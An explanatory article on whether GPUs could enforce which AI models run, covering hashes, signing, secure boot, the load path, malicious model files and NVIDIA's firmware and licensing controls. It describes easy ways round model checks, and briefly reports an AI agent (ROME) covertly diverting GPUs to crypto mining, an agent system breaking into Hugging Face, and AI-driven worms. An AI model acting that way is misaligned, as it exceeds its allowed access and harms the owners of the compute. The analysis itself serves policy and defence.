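# Can a GPU refuse to run an unauthorised AI model? Security features and gaps in consumer and datacentre chips

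## What a GPU does, and who could forbid it to run a model

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel. Chip designers developed it to draw images for video games, which means computing the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. AI models need similar arithmetic, and most now run on GPUs, from the cards in gaming PCs to the accelerators in datacentres. GPUs do not ordinarily check which model they are running. Whether anyone could make them check, and refuse, depends partly on engineering and partly on who has the right to decide what a given GPU may run.

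### The processor and the model

A model consists of a program structure, which fixes the order of the calculations, and weights, which are numbers set during training. A large language model, which reads and writes text, has billions of weights stored in a file. To produce the next word, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which output *i* is the sum of W<sub>ij</sub> × x<sub>j</sub> over all the inputs *j*, where W holds the weights and x the inputs. The outputs of a multiplication don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once.

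Software on the host computer reads the model file. The driver, which passes programs and data to the GPU, copies the model's weights into the GPU's memory as arrays of numbers. It then sends GPU kernels, small programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, for the GPU to execute. The GPU can run these kernels correctly without the model's name, author or licence. An approved model and an unapproved one with the same structure can use the same kernels in the same order and differ only in their weights.

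Ten billion weights at two bytes each take up 20 gigabytes, so the first difference between consumer cards and datacentre accelerators is memory. The RTX 5090, a top gaming card from the leading GPU designer, NVIDIA, has 32 gigabytes, according to its product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*. One Rubin datacentre GPU has 288 gigabytes and reads them at 22 terabytes per second, about twelve times the gaming card's rate, according to the table accompanying Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The difference in links between GPUs is even greater. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, while each Rubin GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. NVIDIA joins 72 Rubin GPUs in a single rack and advertises confidential computing across the whole rack, which is hardware protection that keeps even the machine's operator from reading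 the work. It does not sell that protection on its gaming cards.

The gaming card cost $1,999 at launch, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* (2025). Accelerators have no comparable retail price, since buyers mostly negotiate for whole servers or racks. But some customers have bought gaming cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). This can be cheaper than buying datacentre parts and can get around export controls.

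### Hashes, signatures and what rests on them

Engineers already have tools for making a device run only approved software, and most proposals for controlling models borrow them. The simplest is the hash, a short number of fixed length that a computer calculates from an entire file. The glossary entry *hash function*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares a hash to a fingerprint because nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its hash.

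A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether the file has changed since. The signer transforms the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The definitions in NIST's *digital signature* add that the signer cannot later deny having signed, and that a signature does not keep the data confidential. If a developer signs its model's weights, a hospital that downloads them can tell the real file from an altered copy. But the signature stops an altered copy from running only if a program checks it and refuses to run files that fail.

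Firmware is low-level software that comes with the hardware and sits beneath the operating system. NIST's *firmware* describes programs, typically in read-only memory, that cannot change while they run. On a GPU, firmware manages power and clock speeds. One piece of firmware can check the next, but the chain of checks has to begin with a root of trust, which NIST's *roots of trust* calls "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". A typical example is a vendor's public key, fixed in the silicon at the factory. A flaw in the root of trust undermines everything that depends on it.

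Secure boot uses these parts at start-up to load only firmware with a valid signature. For example, a PC with secure boot on will not start from a USB stick unless someone on the PC's list has signed the stick's start-up program. Attestation reports the result to a remote party. In NIST's definition, the device signs a set of measurements held securely in hardware, and the party that requested them validates both the signature and the measurements. The measurements are usually hashes of the software that loaded. A bank might require such a report from a rented server before sending it customer records.

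These security features can establish that a device's own software is genuine, but a GPU with genuine firmware will still multiply whatever matrices the driver sends it.

### Who decides

Whether a model is "unauthorised" depends on who has the authority to forbid it, and several parties have a plausible claim. The owner bought the GPU. The operator of a datacentre, who is often also the owner, sets rules for the customers who rent there. The developer of a model may have released the weights under a licence with conditions, or may never have released them. The chip vendor attaches terms of use to its products and, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, stands to gain from enforcing them, because cheap gaming cards that can do datacentre work undercut its more expensive datacentre chips.

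Governments come last in the chain of possession of a chip but claim the most authority over its use. O'Gara and colleagues write that a government might want a say because AI can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because it has military uses, or because countries want to verify agreements with each other. So far the United States has mainly controlled where the chips go, through export rules that since October 2022 have restricted sales to China and other countries. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that exporters and officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export or how they use it, so the rules restrict harmless and dangerous buyers alike. At the end of 2024, CNAS found no widely deployed technical means of stopping someone from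 using an exported AI chip without the US government's authorisation.

These claims can conflict on a single GPU. Someone may own the GPU, use a model on it in a way that the model's licence forbids, and live in a country with no law on the matter. Four cases show how much the security problem depends on who has the right to forbid a model to run.

**An intruder uses a company's GPUs.** Criminals have done this for years to mine cryptocurrency, and *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) proposes detecting them by the pattern of load on the processor. Intruders could now run AI models this way too. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes self-spreading malware that ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on the GPUs of machines it had taken over. In 15 trials of a week each on an isolated network of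 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 61.8% of them. The researchers had planted known weaknesses on every machine, so the percentage is a poor guide to how far the malware would spread in an ordinary company. Because the malware didn't rely on an AI provider, no provider could have ended the attack by closing an account.

Here the authority and the owner are the same company, which is the best arrangement for a defender. It controls the firmware, the driver, the user accounts and the network, and every check on them serves its interest. But an intruder who gains administrator rights also gains the owner's power to turn those checks off.

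**A tenant breaks a cloud's rules.** The customer is entitled to use the machine and choose the software, but the contract excludes certain models or uses. The operator can end the session at any moment, but it doesn't know what is running, because many customers pay for an environment the operator does not look into. Confidential computing enforces that privacy in hardware. An operator could know exactly what runs by offering a fixed menu of models instead of bare GPUs, though that would be a different product.

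**Someone runs stolen weights on a card of their own.** The authority is now the developer, which has no access to the machine. The thief has the administrator password and as much time as he likes. If the developer persuaded chip vendors to block the hash of the stolen file, the thief could change the hash by altering one weight, with no noticeable effect on the model. An allowlist, under which the GPU runs only approved models, would close that gap, but somebody would have to approve every model that anyone trains or adjusts at home. The developer has a better chance of stopping the thief before the weights are taken. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers have a growing incentive to smuggle weights out of datacentres as models become more powerful and costly, and study how compression would help them. They do not document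 an actual theft.

**An owner runs a model that a law forbids.** A legislature might ban a particular open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. An owner who runs it has stolen nothing and bought the card lawfully, and a check on the card would stop them only if they left it switched on. The state could fine or prosecute them afterwards, as with any other prohibited possession. To prevent the model from running, it would need help from the vendor, which sells the same card in countries with no such law.

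O'Gara and colleagues want hardware controls to target developers of the most advanced models, a handful of companies that often train on more than 100,000 accelerators. They consider it neither practical nor desirable to target small users to the same degree. That focus is reasonable for training, but running a finished model takes far less hardware. The malware that Guan and colleagues built needed one GPU for its reasoning. CNAS adds that the hardware needed for any given dangerous capability shrinks as chips and algorithms improve, so a threshold that looks safe today will cover less each year.

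The owner's own software may also overstep. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent named ROME, describes how the agent diverted GPU capacity to cryptocurrency mining during training without any instruction to do so. The first warning came from a firewall that flagged the network traffic. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the research team as Alibaba-affiliated. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, and DW reported that OpenAI then acknowledged its models were involved. In both incidents, software with legitimate access to computing power acted against its owner's wishes, though neither incident depended on a forbidden model.

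### Protection for the owner and against the owner

Stopping the intruder in the company network and stopping the hobbyist with the banned model require opposite kinds of security. The first kind protects the owner by enforcing rules the owner wants. It keeps out thieves and malware and stops other users of a shared machine from snooping, and the owner will want to repair it if it breaks. The second kind works against the owner, enforcing someone else's rules on a machine that the owner can open, cool, probe, rewire or keep offline, and the owner may welcome its failure.

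Vendors build mostly for the owner because the owner is the customer. CNAS notes that commercial protections are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Hardening a chip to that standard costs money, and few buyers would pay extra for a product that might one day block their work. Buyers may also have good reasons to want an unrestricted chip. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that, after the July intrusion, the company ran its forensic analysis with an open-weight model on its own infrastructure, so that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. An allowlist that omitted that model would have hindered the investigation.

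Privacy is the other objection. The standard warning is the Clipper chip, a device from the US National Security Agency (NSA) with a built-in back door through which officials could read private data. CNAS contrasts it with the security module in Apple's iPhone, which accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems and keeps unauthorised applications off the phone. The contrast is weaker than CNAS suggests, because the iPhone's security holds the owner to Apple's decisions about which software is authorised, as well as protecting the owner from thieves and malware. Customers have accepted those restrictions in a phone. For GPUs, O'Gara and colleagues describe an incentive for the seller. If regulators could reliably monitor AI chips, they might have less need for export controls, and chip companies could then sell to more customers. That would give vendors a commercial reason to build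 protection against the owner, though O'Gara and colleagues caution that regulators might need extremely high confidence in the monitoring before they rolled back any controls.

### Four questions for any check

A control on models could sit in the file, the driver, the firmware, the datacentre's access system or the chip itself. At each of these places the same four questions separate a working control from a feature with a reassuring name:

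1. Who authorises?
2. What exactly does the check examine?
3. What happens on refusal?
4. Who can switch the check off?

Secure Boot on ordinary PCs is a good test case because it is mature and almost universal. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains how it works (UEFI is the standard for PC start-up firmware). By default, Microsoft and the computer's manufacturer decide which programs are authorised, but an owner who wants sole control can replace those lists with their own. Secure Boot checks the signatures or hashes of start-up programs against a denylist, then an allowlist, and treats any program on neither list as untrusted. This still leaves gaps, because the firmware may skip frequently used or unchanged programs during a fast start, and checking depends on software from the bootloader onwards. A blocked program does not run, but the machine may start without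 it if it is not essential.

The owner can switch Secure Boot off in the settings, and some machines ship with it off. Attackers have also found ways to disable it. The BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader to stop enforcement while the machine still showed Secure Boot as active and enforcing. An outside party would have had trouble noticing, because Secure Boot cannot attest its state without a separate security chip and additional setup.

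Secure Boot checks the programs that start the computer. A model file is data that an ordinary application opens later, so a PC with working Secure Boot will still pass any weights the user picks to its GPU.

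## Tracing a model from its file to the GPU

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight chat model with eight billion weights and runs it on a gaming card. At two bytes per weight, the file is 16 gigabytes. Several programs check the data between the opening of the file and the model's first word. These checks are mostly meant to prevent crashes and keep users out of each other's memory, and none of them depends on which model it is.

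### From the file to the first word

The download is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file with the number and size of the layers, and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbered pieces called tokens and back. The hobbyist opens it with a program built on a framework such as PyTorch, which is a library of ready-made operations for AI models. The operating system checks that the user has permission to read the files, and the framework checks the format. In Safetensors, a widely used format, the file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of every array, and the raw numbers follow. The loader checks that the header is valid and that every array lies inside the file, but anyone can edit the names in the header.

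Next, the framework builds the network. It reads the layer sizes from the configuration file, sets up an empty structure and fills it with the weights. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how PyTorch stores the result in a dictionary that pairs each layer's name with its array of weights. The framework checks the shape of each array. If a layer needs a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the framework will reject a smaller one but load any 16.8 million numbers in the right shape.

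The framework then opens a session, which NVIDIA calls a context, on the GPU through the driver. At this point the operating system checks whether the user's programs may use the GPU. The driver gives the program its own range of GPU memory addresses so that it can't read or overwrite another program's data. The driver can tell which program made the request, but for a lot of AI software that program is just "python".

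To copy the weights, the framework requests GPU memory for each array, and the request fails if the card is full. Gan and Ghodsi explain that PyTorch looks for the smallest free block that fits, so each array stays in one piece but the model is scattered across the GPU's memory. The layer names stay on the host. Some datacentre systems use NVIDIA's GPUDirect to move weights straight from storage into GPU memory, bypassing the host's processor. A program that checks for weights in the host's memory would miss weights loaded this way.

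The GPU next needs kernels. Vendors supply ready-made ones for common operations, and frameworks compile others as needed. Gan and Ghodsi used NVIDIA's runtime compiler to compile their own kernels from inside a Python program. NCC Group's Google-commissioned study, *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), lists frameworks for creating custom GPU programs among the places where malware can attack. The compiler checks that the code is valid for the chip, and the driver checks that the launch stays within the chip's limits, such as 1,024 threads in a block. If a kernel tries to access an address outside the program's memory, the GPU stops it with an error. The GPU checks the vendor's signature on its own firmware but doesn't require one on a user's kernel.

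The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, the tokenizer turns it into text, and the calculation runs again with the new token added to the input. A chat application may filter the text before showing it, but the hobbyist can choose an application that doesn't.

A datacentre can also restrict which containers, or packaged programs, its machines accept, but that check happens before any of these steps. Once the work reaches the GPU, little remains to identify the model. The matrix sizes and kernel order might reveal its structure, but developers reuse structures, and a fine-tuned model, which someone has trained further on a smaller set of examples, normally has the same dimensions as its parent. A hospital's version for summarising patient notes and a criminal's version for writing phishing emails could differ only in their weights. No single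 weight shows what a model will do, so a check would have to compare the weights with those of a known model, most obviously by using a hash.

### A worked example with hashes

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba. The number for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A lowercase *h* and a capital *H* differ by one bit in a computer's memory, but the two hashes look unrelated.

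This sensitivity makes hashes good at detecting tampering but bad at recognising models, because a small change to the weights usually makes only a small difference to the output. For example, a toy final layer might choose between the words "cat" and "dog". For each word, it multiplies the inputs 2 and 1 by that word's weights and adds the results to get a score. Someone then rounds the weights to two decimal places to save space.

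| Word and version | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "cat", original | 0.8137 and −0.2941 | 1.3333 |
| "dog", original | 0.4211 and 0.1532 | 0.9954 |
| "cat", rounded | 0.81 and −0.29 | 1.33 |
| "dog", rounded | 0.42 and 0.15 | 0.99 |

The layer picks "cat" both times. But all four weights have changed, so the hash has too.

Engineers call this kind of rounding quantisation when they apply it to a whole model. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the hobbyist's file from 16 gigabytes to about 4, which fits on a much cheaper card. The rounding errors can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and they add up from layer to layer, so very coarse rounding does noticeable damage. Moderate rounding leaves a model useful, which is why people quantise. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights while keeping most of what the model could already do. Spoczynski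 and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that each such change requires a new hash and a new signature.

Some programs quantise the weights while loading them. The arrays in GPU memory then don't match any published hash, even though the file on disk is unchanged.

### Forbidden models and approved models

If a government ordered GPU vendors to block a list of forbidden model hashes, a hobbyist running a model with eight billion weights could get past it by altering just one, which would change the file's hash. A thief with a stolen model file could do the same. People could also get past the list without trying, because volunteers usually publish quantised copies of popular open-weight models in several sizes, and each copy has a new hash.

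Hashing each layer separately would help a little. Gan and Ghodsi's software can do this as well as hash the whole model, so a list of forbidden layers could catch a fine-tuned variant that keeps some of the original layers. The list would still miss a quantised copy, because quantisation changes every layer.

A check could also look for weights that are close to a forbidden model's but not identical. It would need a reference copy of the forbidden model, or at least a good summary of it, and someone would have to set the threshold for a match. The distance between two sets of weights is also a poor measure of danger, because a version fine-tuned to remove its safety training may be closer to the original than a version fine-tuned to learn Icelandic.

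An allowlist avoids the problem of unknown variants by refusing all of them. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post, proposes something similar. A GPU would refuse to load a model's weights unless the model had a certificate of compliance with a safety standard, much as websites have certificates for encrypted connections. The comparison is imperfect because a browser checks a certificate for a visitor who wants to reach the genuine site, whereas the person using the GPU may want to get past the check. According to the post, nobody can yet reliably determine whether a model is safe. Its fallback is to certify the original models that AI companies release and refuse altered versions, although it notes that this would shut out researchers and hobbyists with harmless versions of their own.

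The number of harmless versions is large. According to JFrog (2026), a software security company, Hugging Face added 1.4 million new items in a year, or about 3,800 a day. Not every item is a new model that someone wants to run, but properly reviewing even a tenth of them would take an enormous organisation. The forum post suggests requiring certificates only for dangerously powerful models. A GPU would then have to identify those models from their size and structure alone before it could require a certificate.

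An allowlist is harder to apply to training, because the weights change at every step. A run of 100,000 steps produces 100,000 different sets of weights, which nobody could have approved before the run because they didn't exist yet. The approving body could instead approve the training program or the people running it, but neither approval would establish what the finished model can do.

An allowlist can also let through a model it should block. Low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, whose output the program adds to the original layer's output. The original weights file keeps its approved hash, although the combined model may behave quite differently. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a check must therefore cover the original model, the additions and the link between them.

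Allowlists work where one organisation uses a few models and rarely changes them. A hospital with three approved models on its own servers can list their hashes and treat any other model as a mistake or an intrusion. It would still need a way to make every program on those servers check the list.

### Files that attack the computer

When security companies write about "malicious models", they usually mean files that run harmful code on the host computer when someone loads them, though the model inside may work normally. A model that excels at writing phishing emails can come in a safe file that no scan for harmful code would flag, so stopping such models is a separate problem from stopping malicious files.

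The files can be dangerous because of serialisation, the conversion of a program's data into a form that can be saved to disk. Python's traditional serialisation format, Pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the data, and Python runs them when it opens the file. These instructions can import and call functions. Legitimate models use this to rebuild complicated parts, but an attacker can use it to start a program that steals passwords. That program runs on the host with the user's permissions, possibly before any weights reach the GPU. Safetensors and GGUF, a format popular for quantised models on home computers, avoid this danger by allowing only data in a fixed layout.

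Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found Pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The publishers of those repositories included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and users downloaded the most popular of these models 7.2 million times a month.

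Estimates of how many files are malicious vary widely. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models. The Next Web (2026) repeated these totals in May 2026, when they were already a year old. JFrog's 2026 count was 495 malicious models. eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (2026) reports that the code in those models could steal credentials or let an attacker take over the machine.

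Much of the gap probably comes from what the companies count, since a suspicious instruction isn't necessarily an attack. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes first flagging models that execute code while loading, then checking whether the code is malicious. It warns that its verdicts can differ from Hugging Face's labels in both directions. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a risky function for a legitimate purpose. They also found no attacks in 685 Pickle-based files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. Both vendors sell protection against malicious models, so JFrog's smaller, verified count is the better guide, though it still leaves hundreds of malicious models on a site that many companies download from.

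Software can defend against these files in two ways, but both can also block or flag harmless files. A restricted loader allows only functions on an approved list, so it blocks unfamiliar attacks along with unfamiliar but harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one restricted loader, PickleBall, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models. A scanner reads the instructions without running them and warns the user. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it managed to scan in Qin and colleagues' first test. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged nearly all of them. The sample consisted almost entirely of files that Hugging Face had failed to scan, so it may have been harder than average.

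DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, traces what each imported function does and uses a language model to judge whether that looks like an attack. In a larger test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, the same team assembled the test, and attackers have had little time to adapt. Even if DITTO proves reliable, it will protect the hobbyist's computer from the file but won't restrict what the hobbyist does with the model.

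### Who signs a model, and who checks

Model signing deals with a different risk, that someone replaces or alters a model on its way to the user. In April 2025, a group including engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released a free tool for it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) says that the tool supports models of any format and size. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, it lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, which the publisher then signs. If an attacker changes the weights, the tokenizer or the configuration file, that file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

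The publisher can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that ties the signature to the developer's login or to the automated system that trained the model. The certificate expires soon after signing. A public log permanently records the signature, so a company can find the entry if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

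NVIDIA has signed all of its own releases in its NGC model catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To check a model, a user installs the verification tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs a command. The catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but to confirm that they came from Meta unchanged, a user has to trust NVIDIA or find a signature from Meta. A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a publisher can sign a file that contains harmful code.

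The user decides whose signature to accept and when to check it. Sigstore suggests that a site could check models as they arrive, and users could trust the site or repeat the check. OpenSSF quotes Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who leads the project, advising developers to sign a model when they train it and to verify it at every use. Verifying at every use would also detect changes an attacker makes to the files after the download.

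Checking a model at every use takes time. Gan and Ghodsi found that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive there. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. On a workstation GPU, the fastest version was between 11 and 269 times faster than the processor, depending on the model and the hash function. It used 54 megabytes of extra memory for a model of 8.6 gigabytes, and producing the signature took another 9 milliseconds.

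GPT2-XL is small by current standards. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor takes several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. They put a modern link between host and GPU at 32 gigabytes per second, so the same model would take about three seconds to reach the GPU. If hashing on the GPU scales as Gan and Ghodsi's results suggest, it should add little to that time. The time needed for hashing is therefore a weak reason to leave out a check when a model loads.

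Hashing on the GPU also narrows a gap that Spoczynski and Melara describe between checking a model and using it. If the host hashes a file and loads it afterwards, an attacker could change the weights in between. Even the sample PyTorch code in their paper leaves this gap open. It reads the file from disk once to compute the hash and again to load the model, so someone with access to the disk could swap the file between the two reads. Sentry hashes the copy that the GPU will use. But a check at loading can't detect changes that whoever controls the program makes to the weights in memory later.

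Sentry's bigger limitation for blocking unauthorised models is that it assumes the user runs the check properly. Gan and Ghodsi designed it against attackers who tamper with a model on a website, in transit or on the user's disk. The check is a call in a Python program on the host, so a hobbyist who wants to run a model that fails it can remove the call, ignore the result or use a program without the check. A company can make the check compulsory in its own software, but the person in charge of the machine can still bypass it. Spoczynski and Melara listed tamper-proof checking among the features that would have to wait for new Intel hardware. That hardware would extend to the GPU the protection of a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read.

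The forum post proposes putting the check in NVIDIA's driver. New GPUs generally work only with recent driver versions, so buyers of new cards would have to install one that includes the check. That would stop people who use the standard driver unmodified. However, the driver also runs on the host, where an owner with administrator rights can try to modify or replace it. The driver receives only requests to reserve memory, copy data and launch kernels, so the framework would have to identify which data belonged to a model and supply the certificate. Unless the driver hashed the data it copied, a program could present an approved model's certificate and load another model's weights.

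## Signed firmware and the vendor's own restrictions

Firmware on the GPU is harder for an owner to replace than the driver on the host. Recent NVIDIA GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so most owners could not remove a check placed there. NVIDIA has used its control of firmware and drivers for commercial ends. In 2021 it tried to make gaming cards recognise one kind of work and slow it down.

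### How a datacentre GPU starts

NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs start. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the startup sequence of the H100, a datacentre GPU from 2022, using patents, presentations, a developer-forum post and the driver's source code. Newer generations may differ in detail.

On boards that have a separate security chip (an external root of trust), that chip first checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small control processor inside the GPU. The FSP's boot ROM, start-up code that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, then checks the same firmware again. If the firmware passes, the FSP is running code that NVIDIA signed and nobody has altered since.

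The GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU and manages its resources, comes next. The driver tells the FSP where in the host's memory to find the GSP's first piece of firmware, and supplies a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP uses these to check the firmware before running it. Anyone can create a key pair and sign a file, so the check blocks unauthorised firmware only if the FSP also recognises the public key as NVIDIA's. The first piece of firmware then fetches and authenticates the main GSP firmware. The driver installs this main firmware as an ordinary file on the host's disk, so NVIDIA can update it along with the driver. An owner can overwrite the file, but the GPU should refuse a replacement without a valid signature.

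The GSP then checks and starts SEC2, a processor that NVIDIA designed for confidential computing and whose jobs include wiping sensitive data from the GPU's memory. This step isn't visible from outside the GPU. Gu and colleagues speculate that NVIDIA also signs the SEC2 firmware and that the GSP checks it with a public key stored in the chip.

These signatures prove where the firmware came from and that it is intact, but not that it is free of flaws. An old version with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so either the chip needs another way to reject it, or a remote party has to request an attestation report and check the version number.

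Gaming cards also check signatures, though fewer details are public. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes signature checks on both the driver and the BIOS, the firmware stored on the card. Such checks can limit a card's performance against its owner's wishes. For years, Nouveau, an open-source driver written by volunteers, couldn't run many GeForce gaming cards at full speed because the firmware that raises the clock speed needed NVIDIA's signature.

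AMD's GPUs also have a built-in security processor, which validates and loads the firmware for other parts of the chip. Outsiders know less about the boot sequence of AMD's datacentre accelerators than about that of NVIDIA's. According to CNAS, chips from companies including AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA have many of the features needed to restrict or verify use. But a chip can have these features without using them to check models, and AMD's accelerators, like NVIDIA's, run users' own kernels.

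### What the signatures leave to the user

Once the GPU has started, NVIDIA's signed firmware manages its memory and power and controls access to its processors. The user supplies the kernels and weights, which don't need to be signed.

NVIDIA could in principle write GSP firmware that hashes a model's weights and blocks the model if it is forbidden, but the weights don't have to pass through the GSP. Gu and colleagues explain that in ordinary operation, the driver can write a list of commands into memory and signal the copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, which then fetches the commands and carries them out. To check a model, the GSP would have to intercept these transfers or read the weights from GPU memory afterwards, and hold back the first kernel until the check finished.

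Even if the firmware checked a model's weights, an administrator of the host could alter them in the GPU's memory afterwards unless confidential computing is on. An owner could also keep an older driver and its signed firmware, which would not include the check. To prevent this, NVIDIA would need to make its cards reject old versions, which would be easier on new cards than on the millions it has already sold.

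Requiring a signature on every kernel would be a different sort of control. It would be very disruptive, because each kernel that a framework compiled during a run would need a signature before the work could continue. It also wouldn't distinguish between authorised and unauthorised models, since a signed matrix multiplication kernel would multiply any weights it received.

### Why phones and consoles can refuse a program

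On an iPhone, the chain of checks continues past the firmware to the operating system, which runs only apps with a signature that Apple accepts. Games consoles apply similar checks to games. These devices can block unsigned software because the program that launches software is itself checked, and the owner has no administrator account that would allow them to replace that program.

A single company designs a games console, writes its operating system and approves its games. Publishers submit each title before release, and new titles arrive slowly enough for the company to review them. It also takes a share of each sale, which gives it a reason to pay for strong protection.

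NVIDIA controls the firmware on its GPUs but not the computers they are installed in. Those computers usually run Windows or Linux, and their owners can run any program on the GPU. Customers buy GPUs partly for that freedom. In its marketing, NVIDIA mentions weather simulation and gene sequencing among the uses people have found for its gaming cards. A researcher who had to submit every program for review, as publishers of console games do, would probably buy a different chip.

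Signature checks have failed even on devices that enforce them strictly. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of the NVIDIA chip inside the Nintendo Switch that let owners run unsigned software. Because the ROM was read-only, Nintendo could fix the flaw only in newly made consoles.

The comparison is even weaker for models. Like Secure Boot on a PC, the iPhone's check covers programs, so an approved app can open a model file Apple has never seen. Apple could remove the app from its store, but people who use it with other models would lose it too.

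CNAS notes that many PC games use a security chip called a trusted platform module to prevent cheating. An online game company can enforce a check even on a PC that its owner fully controls, because the player needs the company's servers and the company can turn away a PC that fails. Someone running an open-weight model at home doesn't need anyone's server, so a check can't be enforced this way.

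### A contract, a disabled feature and a licence server

For commercial reasons, NVIDIA restricts how its products can be used, and the GPU itself enforces some of these restrictions much more than others.

The technically weakest restriction is a contract. Around New Year 2018, NVIDIA added a clause to its GeForce software licence that prohibits datacentre deployment (The Register, 2018). DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reports NVIDIA's explanation that it hadn't designed the cards for datacentres, and adds that many people saw the clause as a way to sell more of the company's expensive datacentre GPUs.

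The clause was still in NVIDIA's licence in July 2026. It makes an exception for blockchain processing, which cryptocurrencies depend on. The licence separately forbids customers to provide commercial hosting services with the software. It doesn't define "datacenter", so it is unclear whether a university's server room counts. The licence covers only the software and expressly excludes the sale of the card, which NVIDIA sells outright. A customer who breaks the terms automatically loses the right to use the driver and has to destroy every copy, but the card and the driver keep working. To enforce the clause, NVIDIA would have to find the customer and take legal action.

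Disabling a feature is more effective, because the limit applies whatever the owner has agreed to. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, NVIDIA had for years artificially limited the speed of double-precision arithmetic on GeForce cards. Double precision uses 64 bits per number, which many scientific simulations need and games don't. The limit helped to separate the two product lines until customers began buying GPUs for newer kinds of work that didn't need double precision. These include AI models, which usually need 16 bits per weight or fewer. Current gaming cards also lack an NVLink connection, which restricts AI more because large groups of cards exchange data more slowly without it. Both limits apply to every user, so the GPU doesn't need to identify what a program is for.

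Virtual-GPU licensing comes closer to a GPU that refuses to work without permission. A virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU that a virtual machine uses as if it were its own card. NVIDIA charges for the software, and its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes what happens without a licence. When the virtual machine starts, it tries to borrow a licence over the network from a licence server. If it fails, the virtual GPU works at full capability for 20 minutes. After that, the software caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, the NVIDIA system for general calculations that most AI software for its GPUs depends on. After 24 hours, the cap drops to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working.

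That guide covers version 16 of the software, but NVIDIA still applies the restriction in version 20. NVIDIA's support note *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) explains that a graphics benchmark crashes on an unlicensed virtual machine because it can't set up its work with CUDA disabled. NVIDIA classes the crash as "Not an NVIDIA bug". According to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, the restrictions end once the machine has a licence.

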